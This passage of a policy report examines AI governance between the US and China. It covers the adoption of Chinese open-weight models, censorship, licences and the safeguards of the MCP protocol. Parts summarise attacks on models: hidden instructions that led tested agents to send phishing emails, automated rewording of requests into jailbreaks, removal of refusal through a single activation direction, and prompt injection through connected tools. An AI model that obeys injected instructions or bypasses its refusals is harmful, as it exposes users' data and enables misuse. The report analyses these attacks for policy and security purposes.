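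Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

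If Bessent's version is accurate, it would extend the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to every military decision made with AI. Neither government has published the wording, so nobody can hold Beijing or Washington to it. The general phrase about human control commits China to little, and it does not say which decisions need a person or how much that person must understand.

None of this shows that the American lead won a concession. Better evidence would be a written commitment that Beijing had refused earlier and accepted when it was behind. The two sides may have talked because both feared accidents, and rivals with equal technology might do the same. Britain is trying the wider forum of the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and hopes for a global agreement. The September incident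 channel is the easiest of these promises to check, because the first serious accident will show whether either side uses it.

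## Chinese open-weight models: the most widely built-upon AI

Anthropic could attach conditions to Mythos because nobody else had a model like it. The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by a few months, but developers download and adapt them more than any other open-weight models. If wide deployment gives a supplier influence over safety practice, the safety practices of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI should be spreading with their models.

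### How far ahead Chinese models are

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. Hugging Face gave them past download records for six large developers, and from July 2025 they used a program to record every public model's download total each day. They removed unexplained spikes from the older data, left out models that do not write text, and assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

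By this count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads in total, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by training an existing model further, usually on the developer's own data. A derivative is better evidence of reliance than a download because it takes work to make. In November 2023, 10 percent of new derivatives started from a Chinese model. By February 2026, 70 percent did, nearly all of them from Qwen.

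The report was written for the ATOM Project, which wants more American investment in open models, so a large Chinese lead suits its case. But other measures also show a Chinese lead. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, measures the text that models process rather than downloads. Among the ten open models its customers used most each month, the Chinese share of that text rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern in science. Among the open-weight models used in research papers that relied on a single model family, 60.5 percent were Chinese.

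### Who builds on them in South Korea

Choi Sung-jin, a professor at Hanyang University, studied 1,845 language models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones, according to Lee (2026) in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*. Qwen was the base for 864 of them. In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2 percent and the American share 79.5 percent, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.

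Despite Lee's headline, these models are not necessarily services, since anyone can publish a casual experiment on Hugging Face. Choi's study also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies, none of which reported using Chinese AI services, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*. Yet 李 and 唐 (2026) reported in *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* that 14 of 57 individual developers' public code collections involved Chinese models.

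Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said the two findings are compatible because developers' code records technical choices, while company surveys record formal purchasing and compliance. Some companies may also not know which model is inside the software they buy. The South Korean government was similarly surprised in October, when a legislator pointed out that its shared AI platform for civil servants included a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister responsible for science, promised to replace it with Korean models.

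### Why the counts for Qwen disagree

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that Hugging Face's summer report, published a day before the announcement, gave lower figures. Constellation Research quotes the passage on derivatives. Hugging Face published a newer total in late November, which appears in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

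| Who counted | What they counted | Qwen downloads | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Selected language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | 942 million | – |
| Hugging Face, summer report | Qwen models on its own site in 2026 | 2.045 billion | 151,448 |
| Hugging Face, fall report | Qwen models on its own site | – | More than 170,000 |
| Alibaba | All platforms | More than 3 billion | More than 300,000 |

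Part of the difference arises because Alibaba's figure includes downloads from its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, which Hugging Face cannot track. It is less clear what period Alibaba's figure covers. Rai (2026) wrote in Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Qwen reached 3 billion downloads in the past six months. But CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, described the figure as a cumulative total in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's figure is almost 50% higher than Hugging Face's, and the company has a reason to choose the most flattering method.

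Hugging Face's derivative figures are consistent with each other. The summer report counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Four months at that rate would add about 22,000 to 26,000, which fits the later total. Qwen's lead is also wide enough that the choice of method does not affect its rank. Google's models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million.

### What a download leaves out

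Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files as a download. Automated software tests can inflate this count, because a test that uses a small model may download it again on every run. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models, tried to correct for this by counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. It also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading some of them without really using them. For models created in the year to August 2025, China had 17.1 percent of downloads by this measure and the United States had 15.8 percent. Individuals and international online groups, some of which repackage other developers' models, had more than half.

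Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models that run on a single computer.

Lambert and Brand compared models by dividing each one's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after six months, one of the strongest results for a large model, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American companies can therefore still release an open model that developers want, although they have done so less often.

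Downloads can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds one to the total. The figures also leave out closed models such as Claude and GPT, which nobody can download. According to Bae, the South Korean public uses American AI services while the country's industry builds on Chinese open-weight models. A fair measure of deployment would have to count both kinds of use, and it might put American companies first.

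### Quality and price

In December 2024, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads about seven months later. Lambert and Brand argue that a small advantage in quality can produce a large one in adoption, because developers tend to pick the best open model available. Among open models, then, a lead in capability helped create the lead in deployment.

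Price and control matter more when open models compete with closed ones. 凤凰网 reports Hugging Face's estimate that the leading open models reach a given score two to five months after the closed ones. In DeepSWE, a software engineering test that ran every model with the same agent software, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot) each solved 69 percent of the tasks, against 70 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 74 percent for the leader. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, and Fable 5 cost $13.41. In a test of scientific work, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent.

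These results fit the earlier example of two competing standards, where a subsidy helped the weaker one. A programmer can reasonably give up one point of quality to save 70 percent of the cost, but a laboratory scientist would probably pay for the closed model.

### How well the models refuse

A developer who builds on Qwen or DeepSeek gets the behaviour that the Chinese company trained into the weights, including its refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek R1-0528 very easy to misuse as part of a larger comparison published in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three of them closed, on 19 benchmarks.

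In one group of tests, CAISI had the models work as agents on tasks such as handling email and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or passed on login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the results when he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

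Weak refusals are not limited to Chinese models. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested several models on 50 harmful requests, using an automatic method to reword each request until the model complied or the attempts ran out. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all 50. Among the American models, OpenAI's closed o1-preview complied 26 percent of the time, while the largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 complied 96 percent of the time, close to R1's rate.

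The tests are also dated, because DeepSeek has replaced all three models CAISI examined. The figures describe the models developers were building on in 2025 and may not hold for the current versions.

### Political censorship

Chinese law shapes these models before anyone abroad downloads them. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and regulators test models with politically sensitive questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors.

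Some of these political defaults survive further training. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) studied Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for the Japanese market, and found that some still gave answers that matched official Chinese positions. Through these inherited defaults, a Chinese market-access law affected models in Japan without the Japanese companies having to agree with Beijing or even notice. This is the best evidence so far for Jake Sullivan's argument that Chinese technology carries political settings to buyers who never chose them, although the study was early and covered only one country.

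CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found heavy censorship when testers wrote in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. A company serving Chinese speakers in Singapore would therefore encounter censorship that a developer in Uganda or Brazil might never see.

Companies can remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 subjects that China censors, and Microsoft soon published its own retrained version. But both companies had the money, the expertise and a reason to look for censorship. A small firm that adapts Qwen to answer questions about insurance policies has little reason to ask it about Tiananmen Square, so the censorship stays in the firm's model.

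### Documentation and licences

Developers who build on a model also inherit the gaps in what its original company disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* found no information about how Alibaba collects web pages for training. If a regulator requires a Korean company that built on Alibaba's model to show where the training data came from, the company cannot account for the data Alibaba used. Such secrecy is common outside China too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

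A licence is the one part of the package in which a supplier can write rules directly. Most Chinese licences ask for very little. In Hugging Face's summer count, more than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters had permissive licences, which let companies modify and sell them. Some newer licences are stricter, and 김 describes several from 2026:

- Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a separate contract from companies that sell access to the model if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in a year. Its predecessor, K2, had no such condition.
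- Alibaba added a revenue condition to its largest Qwen 3.8 model, covering AI assistants for coding and office work as well as the sale of access.
- Baidu excluded South Korea, the EU and Britain from the licence for a version of its Ernie model. The exclusion extends to derivatives and even to the text they produce.
- MiniMax excluded the same places, and the United States, from the licence for an image generator.

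The revenue conditions protect income and have nothing to do with safety. MiniMax attributed the regional exclusions to differences in national AI regulation, copyright and content safety. It explained that it can apply safeguards when customers use a model on its servers, but cannot control whether outsiders who modify and run the model comply with the law. Faced with a strict law in Europe, MiniMax declined to license its image generator there rather than build a safer one for everyone.

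The restrictions change unpredictably, so developers cannot treat them as stable rules. Tencent excluded South Korea from a preview model in April but released the final version under a permissive licence in July, and Baidu did much the same with another Ernie model in November. Kim Hyun-ju of South Korea's AI and software industry association complained that terms change within months or weeks, and that nobody has explained why South Korea was left out.

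### Why safeguards in downloaded weights bind so weakly

When someone downloads a model, its developer loses the control it would have over a closed model, and the user can alter the model's tendency to refuse requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models, including versions of Qwen and Llama. They found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they suppressed that pattern, the models rarely refused and otherwise worked almost as well as before.

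People remove safeguards from models of every origin. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 57 percent of the public models with refusals removed were modified versions of Western models and 38 percent were modified versions of Chinese ones.

Developers can also lose safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that ordinary further training can weaken a model's refusals, and that standard tests may miss the change. The developer of an insurance chatbot could therefore lose a safeguard without knowing the model ever had it. A cloud host's filter can replace some of the protection, but only while the model runs on that host.

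Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military purposes, which its licence prohibits. Meta could not see this use or switch the model off. The original developer also cannot recall a flawed release, so an improved version protects only those who choose to install it.

This weakness explains why some inherited defaults are more likely to survive than others. A harmful default, such as political bias on a rarely tested subject, can last because nobody looks for it. A refusal blocks anyone who wants the dangerous answer, which gives them a strong reason to remove it. Inherited defaults are therefore better at spreading subtle influence than at preventing misuse.

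### Can a developer leave Qwen?

Lee quotes a Korean industry official who fears technological dependence more than leaked data. The official worries that sanctions or a licence change could disrupt companies that have built services on Chinese models. Customers who run Qwen on Alibaba's cloud also have more to move if they switch providers.

Developers in Africa have so far found it fairly easy to switch base models. Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a language model for Ugandan languages, on Qwen 3. For newer work it used Gemma, Google's open-weight model, according to Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026). Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese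 models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something that suited them better.

There is reason to expect other projects to follow Sunflower's example, because moving from Qwen 3 to Gemma is not much harder than moving to a later Qwen. Either way, developers have to train the new base model on their own language data, and they can use the same data for both. Hugging Face hosts both model families, and the same software can run them.

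Developers have switched between open models faster than a telephone operator that had installed GSM could have switched standards. European models, mainly from France's Mistral, were the basis for 58 percent of new derivatives in early 2024 but only 4 percent by February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent over the next year and a half. Alibaba has now led for longer than either, perhaps because it releases models in so many sizes, but both earlier leaders lost their places quickly.

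A supplier has little power to impose conditions on customers who can leave this easily. Alibaba could require developers to test their products for dangerous abilities before release, but many would probably choose a model without the requirement.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain.

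Removing dangerous material from a model's training data has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing texts related to biological weapons from the training data of a set of small models. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject much better than models with ordinary safeguards did. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, and an agent that can search the internet may find it.

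Hacking is harder to remove than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Even without the material that Moonshot removed, K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the British tests described earlier. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now use abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted partners.

Several pressures could have prompted Moonshot's decision. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which made the danger clear to those who publish models there. American officials had been discussing restrictions on Chinese models. On 16 October, a week before the release, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Moonshot must have prepared the training data well before that announcement,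 but it may have known the proposal was coming.

Moonshot may also have been imitating OpenAI. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it removed some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from their training data. It also trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what an attacker might achieve. Moonshot's measure resembles the data removal, but applied to cyberattacks. There is no public evidence that Moonshot copied OpenAI, and a company that knows it cannot withdraw its weights could reach the same idea alone.

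If Moonshot was following an American example, the practice passed from a leader in capability to a company with a smaller share of downloads than Alibaba. If it acted to avoid restrictions, governments deserve more of the credit. In either case, the wide use of Chinese models abroad mattered only because it made governments pay attention. The practice has yet to spread further. Adoption by Alibaba would matter most, because its models would carry the practice to the most developers.

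### Washington and Beijing respond

Texas, New York and other American states first responded to DeepSeek's rise in 2025 by banning its app from government devices, mainly because the app sent data to China. Senator Josh Hawley went further, introducing a bill to prohibit all imports of Chinese AI technology. The debate resumed in the summer of 2026. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the preceding weeks. Mozilla, which supports open-source software, welcomed the outcome.

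A ban on the models themselves would have been hard to enforce and would have hurt American companies. 华尔街见闻 relays Hugging Face's finding that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 started from Chinese ones. This overstates the dependence, because many were Chinese models that the chip makers Nvidia and AMD had converted to run well on their own hardware. But some of the use is serious. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, complained that American laboratories were building in silos.

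Other Americans want to compete. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, that cheap open models gave Chinese companies a self-reinforcing advantage, because more users lead to better models, which attract more users. The US government's 2025 action plan had already called for American open models, and companies have since released more of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by late November and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million, according to 凤凰网. Those numbers are respectable for new models but tiny compared with Qwen's.

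Chinese officials and experts describe the restrictions as political. After several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, the foreign ministry objected to using national security to block trade and denied that Beijing requires companies to collect data illegally. Liu, the Shenzhen researcher, told the state-run *Global Times* that South Korean developers had made a rational market choice. He advised them to support several models, keep a plan for moving between them and review each one's security, instead of excluding suppliers by nationality. Following this advice would also reduce whatever influence Chinese suppliers have.

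Beijing could itself restrict the supply. The Next Web reported in August that the government had been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The draft that followed in October leaves the current approach mostly intact, because it exempts technology that companies have already made public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Bae raised the possibility in July that Chinese companies could close their models once they had achieved certain aims. Developers would keep the copies they have, but they would need to find newer models elsewhere as those copies fell behind.

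## Protocols for AI agents: a standard that rivals adopted

Developers can leave Qwen easily because a language model on its own depends little on other software. But an AI agent acts for a user by searching databases, editing files or sending email, so it has to work with programs that many other companies wrote. Agents therefore make AI more like telephony, where a shared standard is essential.

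A protocol is an agreed format for the messages that programs exchange. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within about six months. They adopted the full message format, but the safety practices that came with it have spread much less evenly.

### How an agent uses a tool

Before MCP, programmers usually wrote a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. Linking ten applications to 1,000 services this way would take 10,000 connections. If they all use one protocol, each application and service needs to implement it only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

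The Model Context Protocol specification calls the AI application, such as a chatbot or a programming assistant, the host. The host contains clients, which connect it to servers, and each server is a program that offers data or tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns one called "get_weather", with a short description and the input it needs, a city name or zip code.
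2. The host gives this list to the model. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model chooses the tool and fills in the city.
3. The client sends the server a call with the tool's name and the city.
4. The server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy, and the model uses this to write its answer.

The same four steps would work for a tool that deletes files or pays an invoice. Between the second and third steps, the host can show the user what the model is about to do and ask for permission. A server can also pause a call to request missing information or a confirmation. Before the July 2026 version of MCP, the server needed an open connection while it waited, which was difficult for services that do not keep connections open. The database company Supabase runs one of these services, and now plans to ask users for confirmation before its tools run a query that would delete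 data.

### How MCP spread

Anthropic built MCP to solve a problem its own teams had, according to a company statement reproduced in mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*. Anthropic published the protocol with free software kits and ready-made servers for services such as GitHub and Slack. OpenAI added support in March 2025, and Google announced in April that its Gemini models would follow. Alibaba and Baidu also began supporting MCP that April, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

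On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to programming agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. Docker (2025), also a member, listed the foundation's main members as Anthropic, Block, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Bloomberg, all of them American.

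At the time of the transfer, the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits. By July 2026 monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's maintainers, writing on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog the same day, put the figure at close to half a billion.

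Automated software tests inflate these counts, as they do for models on Hugging Face. Honeycomb, which helps engineers monitor software, provided better evidence of real use when it told the maintainers that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries on its service. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* described MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI services.

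### Why rivals adopted it

Capability explains part of MCP's success. In late 2024 programmers thought highly of Claude, and they would build the first servers. But Anthropic had no clear overall lead, and ChatGPT had far more users.

OpenAI had tried something similar when it had both the strongest public model and the most popular product. In March 2023 it introduced ChatGPT plugins, which let outside companies connect their services to the chatbot, and Microsoft soon said it would support the same format. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024. It may have been too early, since models of that period were worse at using tools. Even so, leading in both capability and deployment was not enough to establish a standard.

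MCP's openness mattered because a competitor could use it without paying Anthropic or asking permission. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot already supported MCP before Anthropic transferred it to a neutral foundation, so the transfer cannot explain their adoption. Other open protocols have done less well. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 with more than 50 partners and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, six months before Anthropic did the same with MCP. Developers adopted A2A more slowly, probably because fewer of them had the problem it solves. A2A lets one agent hand work to another, whereas MCP connects an agent to the services people already use. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which did much the same job as A2A, lasted about six months as a separate project before its developers merged it into A2A.

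The best explanation is that Anthropic offered working tools for a common problem before anyone else had an established solution. Network effects then drove much of the adoption. Protocols of this kind differ little in quality, but developers gain a lot from using the same one as everyone else. In the earlier example of two competing standards, with a quality gap of 1 and a network benefit of 10, a protocol slightly worse than its newest rival would keep attracting developers as long as more than 55 percent of them used it.

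MCP supports the deployment claim, with a qualification. Anthropic didn't begin with the largest ecosystem, and although it influenced how its rivals' products work, it had to give up sole control of the protocol to get the widest adoption. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is now one of the core maintainers, and staff from GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of the main proposals for marking which tools handle sensitive data.

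### Which safeguards are compulsory

Safety recommendations were part of MCP from the start, but few of them are strict requirements.

| Safeguard | Added | Status in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A person can refuse any tool call | November 2024 | Recommended |
| The user consents before a tool runs | November 2024 | A principle that the protocol cannot enforce |
| Servers check inputs and control access | November 2024 | Required, but in general terms |
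| Login and permissions (authorisation) | March 2025 | Optional |
| Labels that identify risky tools | March 2025 | Optional |

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) advised that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who could refuse a tool call (Model Context Protocol (2024)). In technical specifications, "SHOULD" allows exceptions and "MUST" does not. The current specification also states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives such words their binding meaning only in capitals. It also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles and leaves them to the developers of each application.

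The protocol's first full authorisation framework came later, in March 2025, according to the official list of changes cited by IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy. It uses OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, which gives an application a temporary token instead of the user's password. Under the November 2025 rules, authorisation is still optional, but a server that supports it must reject any token issued for a different server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Requiring a login everywhere would be unnecessary, since a public weather service doesn't need one and a server on the user's own computer can get its credentials from that computer.

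In July 2026 the maintainers tightened these rules. A client must now check which login service sent a response and cannot reuse one service's credentials with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the changes apply long-established login practices and introduce no fundamentally new ideas. The same release made large services easier to run, because servers no longer keep track of a continuous session with each client. But SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* warned that the overhaul shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

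### What servers do in practice

*The State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a survey by the security company Astrix, examined about 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88 percent needed some kind of credential. But 53 percent of the servers relied on long-lived keys, which a thief can use until someone replaces them, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

That July another security company, Knostic, found 1,862 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and every one returned its list of tools without requiring a login. Neither sample represents all servers, because open-source code includes abandoned experiments and some of the servers Knostic found may have been public on purpose. The results are consistent with the NSA's assessment a year later that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that MCP spread faster than its security model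 developed.

The NSA also found weaknesses in how applications ask for consent. After a user approves a server, its operator can change what the server does without triggering a new request. Many implementations keep few or no records of what their agents did, which makes incidents hard to investigate. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance published in January by an industry coalition, also identified places where the protocol itself might need to change.

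A login would not prevent one of the main dangers, which is that a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page or an email. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the worst situation, an agent that can read private data, sees untrusted text and can send messages out. An attacker who controls some of that text may be able to get the data. A user can accidentally create this combination by connecting several servers that are each harmless alone.

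### Can software carry its own safety labels?

Since March 2025, a server has been able to label its tools to show whether each one only reads data, can destroy anything, is safe to call repeatedly, and deals with the outside world. If a label is missing, the client is supposed to assume the riskier answer. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reviewed how the labels had worked in their first year, drawing on discussions among staff from GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

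Many servers didn't label their tools, and clients differed in how strictly they treated unlabeled tools as dangerous. A server can also falsely label a destructive tool as harmless, so clients must not rely on labels from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, had asked during the original review how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by treating every label as a hint. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or to isolate the agent from sensitive systems.

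Users disagree about how much protection they want. Developers who build agents to work unsupervised find confirmation requests a nuisance, while large companies want more labels than the protocol has. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17 percent of its users turn on. People also left Amazon's safer storage settings unused while they were optional.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the specification. Each runs a directory of approved servers for its own applications and requires developers who want a listing to label their tools. Claude's directory had more than 950 servers in July 2026. Both companies act as gatekeepers, as Apple does with its App Store, although a developer whose server they reject can still offer it to users elsewhere. MCP spread a common format for safety labels, but the companies that control popular applications are the ones that can make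 developers use it.

### The slower formal route

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Each national standards body has one vote, whereas in 3GPP companies are members in their own right. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and the first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when the committee first met, in Beijing in 2018. American and Chinese organisations both valued leading the committee early on, although leading it does not give them control, because a standard needs the support of many countries.

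SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, eleven months before Anthropic released MCP. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. A company must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and review all of this regularly. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may make mistakes or how dangerous it may be, so a certificate shows that a company has a process but doesn't show that its model is safe.

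Amazon's cloud division obtained a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Both already had staff working on AI safety, so we can't tell from their certificates whether the standard changed anything. The certificates are also too recent to provide much evidence. Research on older management standards is more encouraging. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut their pollution more than comparable plants without a certificate. But pollution is easier to measure than the harm an AI system might do, and regulators were already watching those plants.

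European standards have taken longer. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow approved European standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but their joint AI committee missed that date. In October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedures to try to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

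The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people a system affects. European experts have therefore been writing a separate quality management standard, and companies already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will need to do more work.

NIST, the US standards agency, writes voluntary guidance and usually relies on industry to develop standards. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. In February the center launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. By then developers had been using MCP for more than a year. NIST can still improve the standard that companies have chosen, but it would struggle to introduce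 a different one.

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that companies no longer know which standards and laws to follow. They cite datasets of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 American laws and regulations. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the research, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but the confusion probably hurts smaller companies more because they have fewer lawyers.

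### A compliance record that travels with the product

One proposal would combine the two routes. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that every AI system come with a machine-readable "nutrition label". The label would list the system's identity and purpose, the origin of its training data, its test results, its energy use, and references to audits. Each government would keep its own legal limits but read the same label.

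The main example is a system that helps recruiters sort job applications. One field shows a gap of 0.04 between men and women in "equal opportunity", the share of qualified people the system selects. For example, it might select 60 percent of qualified men and 56 percent of qualified women. The developer would have to prepare this evidence only once, even though a regulator that allows a gap of 0.05 would accept the system and one that allows 0.03 would reject it.

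Wasi and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on a treaty soon, so they expect the label to spread through purchasing. Large public buyers such as the US Department of Defense and EU agencies would start to require it within one or two years. The big cloud providers would agree on a common format after about three years, and smaller countries would adopt it because it costs less than designing their own. ISO and IEC might approve it after four or five years, once it was widely used.

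Cloud computing supports this idea, since SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 spread because customers asked for them. MCP is evidence that rival companies can settle on a common software format within months, but developers adopted it because it immediately made their products more useful. Keeping a compliance record takes the developer time and mainly helps the buyer, so someone with purchasing power has to demand it. The schedule also looks optimistic, because according to the proposal itself, ISO/IEC 27001 took roughly a decade to become common among large companies.

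The label would have the same weakness as MCP's tool labels. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but not that the developer ran a fair test. Wasi and colleagues recognise that the result could be "compliance theater" and want independent auditors to repeat tests on the same data. That would make the record more reliable but bring back much of the cost that the common format was meant to save. Their minimum set of measurements also concentrates on bias, energy and the origin of data, so it would provide little information about the weapons and hacking risks that frontier safety frameworks address.

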